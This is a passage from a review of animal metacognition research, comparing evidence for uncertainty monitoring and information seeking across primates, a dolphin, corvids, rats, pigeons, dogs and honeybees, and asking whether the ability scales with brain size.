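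How well the monkeys transfer what they have learned is also open to dispute. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, called her evidence for a general private cue, such as a feeling of uncertainty, only provisional. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, wrote that monkeys generalize "at least weakly" from one domain to another. Weak transfer could occur because monkeys have a general sense of uncertainty but must learn to apply it to each new task, or because their tendency to choose the decline response happens to be about as strong in the new task as in the old one.

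The dispute is partly about what to call metacognition. In the model, when an animal declines one patch of density 4.5 and answers another, it does so because the patches happened to look different to it, which an observer cannot see. The animal therefore uses private information, but no separate process evaluates that information. Proust adds that learning from rewards does not exclude metacognition. On her account, an animal has to learn from past successes and failures how far to trust its own signals, such as its processing speed, and this learning calibrates its confidence. Crystal proposes that advocates of metacognition also write their theory as a computational model, so that researchers can look for experiments where it and its rivals predict different results.

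### Competition between responses

A monkey that knows the answer tends to respond fast, and its strong urge to touch one picture makes other responses unlikely. If it doesn't know, it has no strong urge and may end up touching the decline symbol or looking around. It would then decline mostly hard tests without having judged their difficulty.

An urge to answer can block the other response only if both are available at the same time. Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test before it appeared, and those of Kornell and colleagues bet after they had answered, so this could not have happened in either experiment. Morgan and colleagues later had rhesus monkeys bet both before and after a memory test, and Subias and colleagues report that the monkeys' bets tracked their accuracy in both cases.

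Making an animal choose before the test excludes competition, but it also gives the animal less information to use. Brown and colleagues found in 2019 that being able to decline tests improved rhesus monkeys' accuracy less when they had to choose in advance than when they could see the test. Before the test, a monkey can use little besides whether it has a memory, but once the pictures appear, it can also judge how familiar they look. A monkey that fails an advance-choice test may therefore still be able to monitor itself when it has more information.

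In the tubes task, looking and choosing do compete. If competing urges explain when a monkey looks, it should look less often when the hidden food is better, because the urge to grab is stronger. Subias and colleagues did not find this drop in Japanese macaques, and Call had not found it in apes, though Subias and colleagues warn that the apes may simply have enjoyed looking at the better food. When looking took more effort, macaques cut down on unnecessary looks but kept looking when they had not seen where the food went. A general habit of searching does not explain this pattern.

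### Disrupting memory directly

In *With his memory magnetically erased, a monkey knows he is uncertain* (2010), Washburn and colleagues weakened a rhesus monkey's memory without changing anything on the screen. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse through the skull briefly disrupts nearby brain activity. They showed the monkey images on one side of its visual field, so that one half of its brain processed them first. When they stimulated that half, the monkey recognized fewer images and chose the "uncertain" response more often than in control conditions.

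A monkey that relied on cues such as the delay or the look of the images would have kept declining at its usual rate, because those cues had not changed. Something in its own processing must have driven the extra declines. But the result comes from a single monkey and does not rule out the model with a constant decline response, in which a weaker memory also leads to more declines.

### Confidence without a change in performance

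If confidence and choice are separate processes, it should be possible to impair one and spare the other. In an experiment by Smith, Coutinho and colleagues, which Hampton cites, a competing task harmed macaques' uncertainty responses more than the perceptual judgments those responses concerned. When Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily deactivated specific regions of monkeys' frontal cortex in 2017, the monkeys became worse at judging whether they had remembered correctly but remembered just as well as before.

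Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, ran a similar experiment on perception. Two macaques compared the resolution of pictures. After each answer, a monkey had to keep its hand on the screen for an unpredictable time to qualify for a reward, and the experimenters measured its confidence by how long it was willing to wait. They stimulated area 46d of the prefrontal cortex with a magnetic pulse, either 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared or 100 milliseconds after the monkey answered. They used a sham pulse for comparison.

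When the monkeys received a sham pulse during the judgment, each further second of waiting multiplied the odds that the answer was right by 1.16 in one monkey and 1.19 in the other. When they received the real pulse at the same moment, waiting time barely predicted accuracy, and metacognitive efficiency fell. The monkeys still answered as accurately and as fast, and on average they waited just as long. The pulse had no such effect when it came after the answer. Cai and colleagues conclude that the monkeys compute their confidence while they are deciding, not while they wait.

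The same experiments offer evidence on whether monkeys use their hesitation as a cue. Without stimulation, four macaques were more often wrong when they answered slowly, but their answer times did not correlate with how long they then waited, so they apparently ignored a useful public cue. After a real pulse during the judgment, slower answers did go with shorter waits (*r* = −0.20). Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys turned to the cue when their usual source of confidence failed.

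These results are hard to explain if one signal directly drives both the answer and the confidence in it. They suggest a further step at which the signal can be distorted. Even if the pulse made the monkeys' waiting erratic, as a defender of the simple model could argue, that alone would not explain why their waiting began to follow their hesitation. The four monkeys' self-monitoring was also largely specific to memory or to perception, which makes a single, general sense of uncertainty less likely.

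Macaques' confidence can also be wrong when nobody has interfered with their brains. In 2017, Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon tested rhesus monkeys' memory for high- and low-contrast pictures. The monkeys remembered both equally well but were more confident about the high-contrast ones. Psychologists call this kind of gap between confidence and accuracy a metacognitive illusion. People have similar illusions, and Ferrigno and colleagues (2019) conclude that both species base their confidence partly on salient features of what they see.

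This also gives skeptics some support, because contrast is a public cue. But if relying on public cues ruled out metacognition, it might rule it out in people, who may rely on them too. Subias and colleagues therefore question whether researchers should automatically discount any animal judgment that rests on an external cue. Hampton takes the illusion as evidence that a monkey's confidence and its choice are based on different information.

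### Being uncertain and knowing it

Carruthers and Williams develop a full alternative from Perner's distinction between being uncertain and knowing that one is uncertain. On their account, a macaque facing a hard judgment imagines choosing each symbol, foresees that the choice may well end in a time-out, and feels bad about it, so opting out feels better by comparison. The animal's thought, "This will probably go badly," is about a choice and its consequences rather than about itself, as "I am uncertain which patch is denser" would be. The account does not rely on simple associations, and in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* Carruthers endorses Smith's criticism of associative explanations.

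They explain the tubes task in a similar way. A monkey that has not seen where the food went is curious about where it is, which is a question about the world. The monkey does not also need to think that it lacks knowledge. A process can also control another process without representing it. Attention, for example, controls perception but is not generally considered metacognition.

People who perform the same opt-out tasks often say they opted out because they felt uncertain, and their pattern of responses resembles the macaques'. Carruthers and Williams reply that people are poor at identifying the causes of their own behavior. A person who is asked why she opted out will reasonably infer that she was uncertain, even if she had no such thought when she chose.

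They also cite an experiment by Nicholson and colleagues (2019), who gave adults with and without autism a task modeled on the macaque tests and another in which they stated their confidence. Performance on the two tasks hardly correlated. Autistic participants did as well as the others at opting out but worse at stating their confidence, and only the stated judgments were related to how well people inferred others' mental states. Unreliable measures could explain the weak correlation, but they less easily explain why autism affected only one task.

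Carruthers and Williams conclude that the opt-out task does not measure metacognition at all. But the result also fits Proust's distinction between procedural and declarative metacognition. Carruthers and Williams concede that these might be two separate capacities, but see little reason to think so. They add that if the two are separate, what monkeys do would not be a first step toward explicit human self-awareness.

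Proust's main reply is that monkeys respond to the state of their own information as well as to expected rewards. She cites an experiment by Zakrzewski and colleagues in which macaques collected tokens for classifying patches correctly and lost all of them after an error. Before answering, a monkey could cash in its tokens, but doing so brought a time-out. The monkey still had to complete the trial, so cashing in did not let it escape an unpleasant stimulus. The monkeys often cashed in when they were uncertain. Proust infers that they combined their uncertainty about the answer with the size of the possible loss.

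That result counters the claim that monkeys merely avoid difficult stimuli, but it does not refute Carruthers and Williams, since an animal that foresees risks would also protect a large pile of tokens. A recording study that Proust cites is more telling. It found activity at the front of macaques' brains that differed between right and wrong answers before any feedback and did not track differences in reward. To appraise a risk, an animal has to estimate its chance of success, and when two trials look the same, that estimate has to come from how well the animal saw or remembered. Proust therefore asks how a curious animal detects that it is missing information, and what standard it uses to judge how much is missing. She thinks that if Carruthers's theory can explain both, it will be very close to her own.

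Carruthers responds that this makes metacognition trivial, because the systems that control movement and combine information from the senses also predict and correct errors. Proust replies that those systems work automatically, whereas a feeling of uncertainty is available to the whole animal, which can act on it or ignore it when deciding whether to search, wait or decline.

Subias and colleagues suggest using the frontal-cortex experiments to approach Perner's objection. Monkeys with a disrupted prefrontal cortex still had the knowledge they needed to answer, but they behaved as if they did not. So having knowledge is not enough to produce confidence in it. This supports the idea that confidence requires a second process, though that process may not represent the monkey's knowledge as knowledge.

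Hampton's standard for introspection is less demanding than Perner's. He requires only that the cue that makes a monkey decline a test be private, and he sees no reason an animal couldn't learn to respond to the state of its memory as it learns to respond to a light. In 2009 he thought that public mechanisms could explain most of the published results, and he only tentatively favored introspection as the explanation of his own. By 2019 he held that some of monkeys' metacognition appears to be introspective. He describes three things a monkey might be detecting: a bare signal that a memory is present, with no access to its content; the vividness of a picture it calls to mind; or the circumstances in which it saw the picture. Any of these would give it privileged access to its own memory without requiring the concept of remembering.

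## Uncertainty monitoring in apes, capuchins, dolphins, corvids and smaller-brained animals

Rhesus macaques do well on most kinds of uncertainty test, but finding out whether uncertainty monitoring goes with general capability requires comparing species that differ widely in their other abilities. Researchers have tested apes, capuchins, lemurs, dogs, one dolphin, several kinds of bird, rats and honeybees, though usually only a handful of animals and often with a single design.

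### Apes

Call and Carpenter's original tubes experiment in 2001 involved six chimpanzees, three orangutans and a group of children. All three groups looked into the tubes more often when they had not seen where the food went. Subias and colleagues report that three of the chimpanzees and one of the orangutans also looked when they had no need to.

An ape might look into the tubes without monitoring its own uncertainty, by searching until it sees food. Call tested that explanation in 2010 by shaking the tubes so that the food rattled in one of them. If the explanation were right, apes should look just as often after hearing the rattle. But chimpanzees that had already learned to use such sounds looked less, as Lambert and Osvath recount in *Investigating information seeking in ravens (Corvus corax)* (2020). Apes also looked more after a longer delay, when their memory of the hiding place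 would have faded. When looking took more effort, they mainly cut unnecessary looks.

These results are evidence against a fixed habit of searching, but not against competition between responses. Hearing the rattle may strengthen an ape's urge to grab that tube, and a faded memory may weaken the urge. Subias and colleagues think such competition is still possible in most tubes experiments.

An animal may choose a safe option only because no other option attracts it strongly. Suda-King tested orangutans in 2008, and gorillas with colleagues in 2013, on a task that can exclude this explanation. An ape could either try to remember which of several cups hid two grapes or take a safe cup that always held one. Both species tended to take the safe cup when they lacked information. But when the apes had to choose before the memory test, only one orangutan and one gorilla avoided the tests they were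 likely to fail. Weak attraction to the other cups may explain why the rest took the safe cup at other times.

Chimpanzees have done better at judging answers they have already given. In a 2015 experiment by Beran and colleagues, chimpanzees took a memory test on a computer, and a dispenser some distance away delivered food for right answers. A chimpanzee lost the food if it didn't reach the dispenser in time, so it had to set off before learning whether it was right. The chimpanzees set off more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Competition cannot explain this, because they had already answered, but their own hesitation might. In 2021, Allritz and colleagues found that three chimpanzees' hands wavered more between pictures on a touchscreen as a task got harder. A chimpanzee could learn that wavering means food is unlikely. Allritz and colleagues argue that using one's own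 wavering this way could count as metacognition, whereas Hampton would treat the wavering as a public cue.

All these experiments concern whether an ape has some piece of information. O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, instead tested whether apes reconsider something they already believe. They showed 18 apes two boxes, each with a reward visible through a window. After an ape chose the box with the bigger reward, the experimenter rotated both boxes to show a second window on each. On some trials, lenses in the windows made the other reward look bigger from the new side. The ape could then peek in from above before making its final choice.

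The apes peeked more often when the two views conflicted than when they agreed. So did five-year-olds, but not three-year-olds. When the views conflicted, participants were more likely to look first into the box that the new view counted against, so their earlier impression was still guiding them. O'Madagain and colleagues conclude that the participants were comparing the reasons for two beliefs. Skeptics can reply that an ape with two conflicting impressions of a box may simply be curious about it. The difference between the three groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.334), so it is somewhat uncertain how strongly the apes contributed to the overall effect.

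In a second experiment, 17 apes saw food go into one box and then watched a partner choose the other. Children tended to recheck after such a disagreement, but the apes didn't. O'Madagain and colleagues showed that the apes had been paying attention to the partner, because they followed its choice 63% of the time when only the partner could see the food. Children did so about 90% of the time. Apes that trust their partner less have less reason to doubt themselves when they disagree with it, so their failure to recheck may reflect low trust more than poor self-monitoring.

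Apes also seek information in tasks other than finding hidden food. Chimpanzees and orangutans have checked a tool's properties before using it, and language-trained chimpanzees looked into a box before naming an object inside that they had not seen. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* argues from such behavior that apes not only feel uncertain but can sometimes work out that they lack a particular piece of information and find a way to get it.

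Individual apes differ a great deal, however. In a 2018 experiment by Perdue and colleagues, two of three chimpanzees failed to transfer their tool use to new conditions or to infer where food was. Macaques look more uniform, but Subias and colleagues note that macaques usually receive extensive computer training, whereas apes get little training and few trials. The more uniform results therefore don't show that macaques monitor themselves better than apes.

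### Capuchins and lemurs

Results from tufted capuchins, which are South American monkeys, are much less consistent. In 2009, Beran and colleagues had capuchins classify patches of pixels as sparse or dense. The capuchins used a third symbol well when it meant "intermediate" and earned food for patches of medium density, but they rarely used it when it meant "uncertain" and earned nothing, even though wrong answers brought penalties.

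This affects how to interpret macaques, which do use the "uncertain" symbol. If macaques treated it as a label for middling patches, capuchins should have been able to do so too. Subias and colleagues take the contrast as evidence against that explanation. But capuchins earned food for using the "intermediate" symbol and not for using the "uncertain" one, so they may have had too little reason to use the "uncertain" symbol.

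How much reason the capuchins had to skip depends on their attitude to risk. When skipping earns nothing, a monkey guessing between two answers should skip only if the penalty for a wrong answer outweighs the food for a right one. A capuchin that does not much mind penalties should keep guessing, even if it knows it is guessing. In 2016, Beran and colleagues changed the rewards and found that capuchins used the uncertain response more on trials they were likely to fail, though still not often.

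Memory tests have also given mixed results. Two capuchins that Fujita tested in 2009 declined more tests after longer delays, but they still accepted many tests they were likely to fail. Only one was more accurate on tests it chose than on tests it had to take. In a 2018 experiment by Takagi and Fujita, capuchins chose the task they were better at, but were not significantly more accurate than when they had no choice.

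In 2006, Paukner and colleagues found that capuchins in the tubes task looked into transparent tubes, where they could already see the food, and into bent opaque tubes, where looking could never reveal it. In a later experiment by Basile and colleagues, three of five capuchins looked significantly less often when they had seen the food go in. Unlike apes and macaques, capuchins reduced both necessary and unnecessary looks when looking took more effort. They did better with fewer cups, which suggests that some of their errors come from task difficulty rather than poor self-monitoring.

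The clearest positive result in capuchins comes from a 2020 experiment in which Smith and colleagues adapted the chimpanzee task with the distant food dispenser. The capuchins took a computer memory test in one place and collected any food in a separate room. The timing of their answers and movements before feedback tracked whether they were right, though less precisely and flexibly than in chimpanzees. This design suits animals that like risk because they do not have to give up a chance of food for a safe alternative. As with the chimpanzees, however, the capuchins could have relied on their own hesitation.

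Subias and colleagues found only one experiment on lemurs. In 2020, Taylor and colleagues gave the tubes task to red-bellied, ring-tailed and black-and-white ruffed lemurs and saw no sign of metacognition. The lemurs may not have watched the food go in, or may not have understood that they could see through the transparent tubes. Looking may also have been so easy that they had no reason to be selective about it. Lemurs rely heavily on smell and sound, so Subias and colleagues suggest testing them with those senses. A single failure on a visual task is weak evidence that lemurs lack uncertainty monitoring.

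### One dolphin

The opt-out test of uncertainty began with a bottlenose dolphin named Natua, in an experiment that Smith and colleagues published in 1995. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the procedure. On half the trials, Natua heard a 2,100 Hz tone and had to touch a "high" response. On the other half, he heard a tone between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz and had to touch "low". He could also decline a trial, which took him to an easy one.

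Natua's threshold, where he could barely tell low tones from the high one, was about 2,080 Hz. He declined trials most often near 2,085 Hz, about an eighth of a semitone below the high tone. On some trials he swam slowly, waggled his head or moved his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch rated these behaviors. Their ratings yielded a general factor of hesitation that varied with pitch much as his declining did.

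Critics proposed that Natua learned to avoid tones near the threshold because they had earned him few rewards. Smith and colleagues reply that a dolphin is very unlikely to hear 2,085 Hz as a distinct middle pitch, especially when tones come about a minute apart. They argue that a tone at the threshold is one that might be high or low, not a third stimulus to avoid, so the animal needs some further process to decide what to do.

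This reply counts against the idea that Natua had learned a third category, but it is weaker against the model with a constant decline response, which does not need a third stimulus. Declining also led to an easy trial, so the response could plausibly have gained some strength that way. Smith and colleagues object that such models could fit even the responses of a person who was plainly thinking about her own uncertainty. That is true, but the models could still be correct about Natua, and response patterns alone cannot settle the question. His hesitation is also ambiguous, since it may have expressed his uncertainty or been a cue he used to decide when to decline.

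The evidence for uncertainty monitoring in cetaceans comes entirely from one dolphin, Natua. Thirty years after he was tested, *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* (Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues, 2025) cites results from no other dolphin, and there seems to be no later experiment on another dolphin or whale. One animal can show that a dolphin is able to behave this way, but not how common the ability is among dolphins or whether it extends from hearing to memory. Nobody has offered a dolphin the choice to decline a memory test before it begins.

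### Crows, scrub-jays and ravens

Corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays, are obvious candidates for metacognition because many of them hide food and could benefit from knowing how well they remember where it is.

In 2012, Goto and Watanabe gave large-billed crows a memory test with an escape option. When the option came after an answer, the crows used it more often if they had answered wrongly. When it came before the test, they used it more often after long delays than after short ones. But Iwasaki, Kuroshima and Fujita (2019), in *Pigeons Show Metamemory by Requesting Reduced Working Memory Loads*, point out that the crows could have used the length of the delay as a cue instead of the strength of their memory. Goto and Watanabe concluded that crows can judge their memory retrospectively but not prospectively. In the retrospective test, the crows could have relied on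 their own hesitation in answering. The prospective test would have ruled this out, but the crows did not pass it.

Western scrub-jays have not been given an opt-out test, but they seem to look for information they lack. In 2014, Watanabe and colleagues let them watch through peepholes as people hid food. A jay could learn where the food would be through one peephole, while the other showed it food it could find anyway. The jays spent longer at the peephole that gave them useful information. They could have done this by learning which peephole was more worth watching, without considering what they already knew.

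In 2016, Watanabe and Clayton gave scrub-jays a two-tube version of the tubes task. The birds looked more often when they had not seen the food go in, after a delay, and after watching someone move the food from one tube to the other. The last result is the most interesting because a jay that simply reaches for the last place it saw food should not look more after a visible move. The move might well make a jay less sure, however, if its memory of the second place competes with its memory of the first.

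Lambert and Osvath gave a similar task with three tubes to five hand-raised ravens, and each bird completed 96 trials. The ravens touched a button to choose a tube, so looking and choosing were separate actions. They looked into at least one tube on 95% of trials, including 93% of those where they had seen the food go in. They averaged 1.5 looks per trial when they had seen the food go in and 2.2 when they had not.

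Memory could produce that difference without uncertainty monitoring. A bird that starts at a random tube and searches until it finds the food needs an average of (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 looks. If it remembers where the food is and goes there first, it needs one. The ravens' looks therefore show that they remembered the location, but not that they monitored whether they remembered it.

The ravens may still be able to monitor their own uncertainty, even though they checked constantly. Looking took almost no effort and the food was a favorite, so it made sense to check even when they were fairly sure. Ravens also steal one another's stores and sometimes pretend to hide food, so a raven may learn that a place where it saw food hidden can be empty. Lambert and Osvath suggest making it harder for the birds to look, for instance by having them open a door first.

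### Seven Eurasian jays

Loconsole and colleagues gave Eurasian jays an opt-out test. A jay watched an experimenter put its favorite food under one of two red cups and then shuffle the cups. On easy trials the experimenter moved them once, and on hard trials three or four times. The jay could then lift one red cup, or lift a blue cup that always covered its second-favorite food. Seven of the nine birds completed the experiment, with 44 trials planned at each level of difficulty.

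| Jay | Opted out, easy trials | Opted out, hard trials | Correct when it took a hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaylo | 38% | 75% | 82% |
| Dolci | 7% | 73% | 83% |
| Poe | 16% | 71% | 80% |
| Chinook | 7% | 43% | 64% |
| Stuka | 11% | 37% | 34% |
| Homer | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| Godot | 12% | 14% | 40% |

Only Jaylo, Dolci and Poe opted out of hard trials significantly more than half the time, the level that Loconsole and colleagues used as chance. But half is a questionable standard, since a bird choosing among the three cups at random would opt out a third of the time. Comparing each bird's hard and easy trials is more informative, and every jay except Godot opted out about twice as often or more on the hard trials.

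The jays may not have been monitoring their memory, because they could see what made a trial hard. A bird that had learned to take the blue cup after a long shuffle would also opt out more on hard trials. Loconsole and colleagues answer that such a bird should have performed at chance on the hard tests it did take, but Jaylo, Dolci and Poe were right about 80% of the time.

But their accuracy does not rule out that they relied on the cue. Suppose a jay can follow the cups through three moves but not four, and the hard trials are split equally between the two. If it takes the blue cup whenever it sees a fourth move, it will opt out of half the hard trials and be right on the rest, using only a visible cue. Alternatively, Dolci may just have been good at following cups, and might have scored 83% across all the hard trials even without the option of the blue cup.

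To tell these possibilities apart, researchers needed to compare chosen and forced tests after the same number of moves, but the blue cup was present on every trial, so no test was forced. The accuracy figures also come from few tests because the three birds opted out so often. Dolci took only 12 hard tests and got 10 right.

Loconsole and colleagues present the result as filling a gap, because crows had failed to judge their memory before a test. But the jays chose between the blue and red cups while all three cups were in front of them, so competition between responses could also explain why they chose the blue one. The experiment does show that most of these jays adjusted their choices to difficulty, and that at least Dolci and Jaylo gave up a strongly preferred food in doing so. Poe's preference was weaker, so it gave up less by opting out.

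Loconsole and colleagues think the birds that opted out less probably differed in boldness, hunger or self-control, not in their ability to monitor themselves. That is plausible for Godot, who took most hard tests and got 60% of them wrong. But if motivation explains why some birds opted out less, it might also explain why others opted out more, since a cautious bird would take the safe cup more readily.

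### Rats, pigeons and dogs

Foote and Crystal adapted Hampton's monkey test for rats in 2007. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. Before the levers for answering appeared, it could poke its nose into one hole to take the test or another to decline. It got six pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong answer and three for declining. The rats declined more often when the noise was close to the middle of the range, and their accuracy on these noises fell further when they had to take the test than when they chose to.

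These data come from three rats. The other five never declined, according to *Metacognition in the rat*, a critique on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the experiment. They had little reason to decline, because a rat guessing between two levers earns an average of three pellets, the same as it gets for declining. Declining would have made its rewards steadier but not larger. The five rats' behavior is therefore weak evidence of whether they knew when they were guessing.

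According to the same critique, the three rats may have learned to sort the noises into three categories, pressing one lever for short noises, pressing the other for long ones and declining medium ones. This would explain why they sometimes declined easy noises that they almost never got wrong on forced tests. A rat might mistake a short noise for a medium one and decline it, but would rarely mistake it for a long one. Crystal himself came to think that models without metacognition can reproduce the rats' results.

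Rats have also been inconsistent about seeking information. In an experiment by Roberts and colleagues, a sign in a maze showed which path led to food. When a barrier hid the sign, the rats did not look around it, and their accuracy fell as the barrier hid more of it. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* reports a pilot study in which none of four rats sought information adaptively before they needed it.

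In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, Yuki, Sakurai and Yanagihara (2023) thought that looking might not have been worth the effort in earlier tasks. They trained six rats to keep poking their noses into a hole on one wall until a hole on the opposite wall lit up, usually after about eight seconds, and then switch to that hole. In one task, the second light was dim and the first stayed on, so the rats had to look back to know when to switch. In the other, the first light went out when it was time to switch, so they didn't need to look. The rats looked back three times as often in the first task, and they did so less as they learned the timing.

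This fits the idea that rats check when they lack information and stop once they have it. But the rats also moved around less overall as they learned, and looks that came too early went unrewarded, so ordinary learning could have reduced these looks. The experiment shows that rats can adjust their checking to how useful it is, which an animal might do without representing what it knows.

Pigeons failed the most demanding tests for years. In 1999, Inman and Shettleworth gave them a memory test with three options. A right answer earned six pellets, and skipping the test earned three. Guessing would earn only two on average, so a pigeon that had forgotten would do better to skip. The pigeons often skipped after long delays if they could see the test, but not if they had to decide before it appeared. Sutton and Shettleworth found the same failure in 2008, even after confirming that pigeons chose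 sensibly between risky and safe rewards.

Iwasaki and colleagues suspected that these tests took up so much of the pigeons' working memory, which holds information in use, that too little was left for self-monitoring. So they tested long-term knowledge. Pigeons had to peck three pictures in a fixed order and could ask for a hint that framed the next one. Correct answers earned food less reliably when the pigeon had used a hint. In an experiment published in 2013, two of four pigeons asked for fewer hints as they mastered a new list of pictures.

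The hint symbol appeared next to the pictures, so competition between responses could explain this result. In 2018, Iwasaki and colleagues had the pigeons decide whether to ask for hints before seeing the list. The color of a start symbol signaled whether a familiar or a new list was coming. Two of four pigeons asked for hints more often before a new list, and one of them did so from the earliest sessions.

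These two had not learned to connect the colors with hints during training, and the bird that succeeded early had little time to learn the connection during the test. This is evidence against the skeptical explanation that they had learned that one color meant trouble. If Iwasaki and colleagues are right about working memory, general capability could affect self-monitoring indirectly. An animal with more working memory could monitor itself during harder tasks without having any special capacity that pigeons lack.

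Results for dogs also differ between tests. Lambert and Osvath describe one experiment in which dogs did not look for food they had not seen someone hide, and another in which dogs turned to people who could inform them. In 2018, Belger and Bräuer found that dogs checked more often when they had not seen which of two barriers hid a toy or food. The dogs also checked more when the food was better, but not after longer delays, when a dog that monitors its memory should have been less sure.

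### Honeybees

A honeybee's brain is about the size of a sesame seed. In *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, Perry and Barron (2013) trained free-flying bees to tell whether a target was above or below a black bar. The target above the bar held sugar solution and the one below held bitter quinine. Targets closer to the bar were harder to tell apart. On some trials, a bee could leave through an exit without choosing.

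The bees left more often when the choice was hard, and chose correctly more often when they could leave than when they couldn't (a chosen-forced advantage). Some also used the exit in a new task. Researchers had presented the same combination of results as evidence of metacognition in monkeys.

Only some bees behaved this way. An earlier conference abstract, Perry and Barron's *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (2012), describes 33 bees, 23 of which learned to tell above from below. Ten of those 23 learned to use the exit and returned for enough trials, and four of the ten transferred this behavior to the new task. The abstract's main results, including the chosen-forced advantage, come from those four. *To Bee Or Not To Bee* (2013), a blog post, objects that the published experiment's conclusions rest on ten bees that behaved very differently from one another.

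The bees could also have learned that a target close to the bar often meant a bitter drink, and left to avoid it. Perry concedes this in The Conversation's *What bees don't know can help them*, but questions whether it is a simpler explanation than uncertainty monitoring. A bee would still have to distinguish hard trials from easy ones and value them differently, which might take its brain as much work as computing its uncertainty. He thinks only studies of the brain can show which explanation is right.

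If the bees were monitoring their uncertainty, a very small brain is enough for this kind of self-modeling, and high general capability is not necessary. If they were not, an animal can opt out selectively, gain accuracy by doing so and apply the same response in a new task without self-monitoring, so these behaviors alone would not show that a monkey or jay monitors its uncertainty.

Tests that remove visible difficulty and competition between responses allow more telling comparisons. For example, an animal may have to accept or decline a memory test before it appears. Rhesus macaques succeed on these tests. One orangutan and one gorilla used the option well, two pigeons did something similar with hints, and crows fell short. Nobody has reported such a test with honeybees.

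### The evidence by species

Subias and colleagues rate the evidence for metacognition as high in chimpanzees, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus macaques, moderate in bonobos, capuchins and Guinea baboons, and low in lemurs. Their ratings depend on success in several kinds of test with suitable controls, but not on how many animals succeeded. The ratings below also depend on how many animals passed and whether visible cues could explain their success, so they are lower for orangutans and gorillas. A species with a weak rating may still have the ability, because the rating reflects only how thin the evidence is.

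| Species | Test | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaques, for comparison | Opting out, betting, tubes | Success on all three, including choices made before a memory test | Strong |
| Chimpanzees | Tubes, going to collect food before feedback, conflicting views | Looked when they lacked information and set off more often after right answers | Fairly strong, though individuals differ |
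| Bonobos | Tubes | Looked more when they had not seen the food go in | Moderate, from one design |
| Orangutans and gorillas | Tubes, safe cup | Passed the tubes task, but only one of each species used the safe cup well before the test | Moderate |
| Guinea baboons | Seeking information on a computer | Sought it when they lacked it | Moderate, from one experiment |
| Tufted capuchins | Opting out, tubes, going to collect food before feedback | Rarely opted out, looked needlessly, but moved in line with their accuracy | Mixed |
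| Three lemur species | Tubes | No sign of monitoring | Weak in either direction |
| Dogs | Looking behind barriers, turning to people | Positive in some experiments and not in others | Weak |
| Bottlenose dolphin | Opting out of judging tones | Declined most near the threshold | Weak, from one animal |
| Large-billed crows | Escaping before or after a memory test | Succeeded after answering, but may have used the delay as a cue before the test | Weak to moderate |
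| Western scrub-jays | Peepholes, tubes | Looked longer or more often when they could learn something useful | Moderate for seeking information |
| Ravens | Tubes | Looked on nearly every trial | Uninformative, because looking was too easy |
| Eurasian jays | Opting out after a shuffle | Three of seven opted out of most hard trials | Weak to moderate, without forced trials |
| Rats | Opting out of judging durations, looking back | Three rats declined hard tests, and six looked back when it was useful | Mixed |
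| Pigeons | Escaping a memory test, asking for hints | Failed to escape in advance, but two of four asked for hints in advance | Weak to moderate |
| Honeybees | Opting out of a visual choice | Left hard trials more often and gained accuracy | Weak, with a visible cue to difficulty |

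## Does metacognition rise with brain size or measured intelligence?

Researchers have directly tested for a link between metacognition and brain size in only a few species. The evidence is better in humans, because researchers can give hundreds of people the same tasks, but the answer depends on how they measure metacognition.

### Four species and their brains

Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals*, pooled 11 papers in which pigeons, rats, large-billed crows or honeybees could opt out of a test. They calculated each animal's chosen-forced advantage and how much more often it declined the hardest tests than the easiest.

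Across the pooled data, the animals were about 6 percentage points more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take (chosen-forced advantage 0.060, 95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.092). They declined the hardest tests about 30 percentage points more often than the easiest (opt-out effect 0.297, 0.154 to 0.440). Qu and colleagues conclude that the four species can monitor uncertainty, though they accept that associative learning might explain the results.

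Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was above 90% for both measures. Species did not explain a significant part of that variation, but test design explained some of it. The chosen-forced advantage depended on whether the test measured memory or perception (*p* = 0.013), and the opt-out effect depended on whether the animal opted out before or after the test (*p* = 0.031).

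Qu and colleagues compared the scores with each species' brain weight, number of neurons and brain-to-body ratio, and found no significant correlation. A significant result was unlikely with only four species, because a correlation across four data points has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Testing more pigeons does not help, because they all have much the same brain size. The sample also leaves out large brains. The analysis did not cover primates, and Qu and colleagues excluded the dolphin because a single animal gave them too little data, so the largest brain in the comparison is a crow's.

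Scores are also hard to compare between species because experimenters adjusted the difficulty to suit the animals they were testing. That makes sense within one experiment, but a "hard" test for a bee and a "hard" test for a crow have no common scale. An animal's accuracy advantage on chosen tests over forced ones also shrinks when the animal rarely fails.

Qu and colleagues also counted how many of 123 animals from eight species had successfully sought information at least once. All the ravens had, as had 85% of western scrub-jays, 82% of rats and 64% of pigeons, but only 38% of dogs and 33% of dingoes. None of the horses had, nor had the one arctic fox. Horses have far larger brains than jays, so this ranking looks like evidence against any link with brain size.

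This comparison is weak evidence because the tests differed so much. The horses first learned to use a visual cue to find food, and then had to move or look behind a sheet to see the cue. The scrub-jays only had to look into tubes or through peepholes. Requiring only one success also makes a test very easy to pass. An animal that searches everywhere out of habit will pass, as the ravens that looked into tubes on nearly every trial did.

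MacLean and colleagues' study of self-control is an example of a better comparison. It tested 36 species and found that absolute brain volume best predicted success. In one task, an animal had to reach around to the open end of a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing at the food through its wall. In the other, it had to search where it had just seen the food go, instead of where it had found food before. Neither task requires an animal to know anything about its own knowledge, so the result does not apply to metacognition, but it does show that a relationship with brain size can emerge when enough species take the same test.

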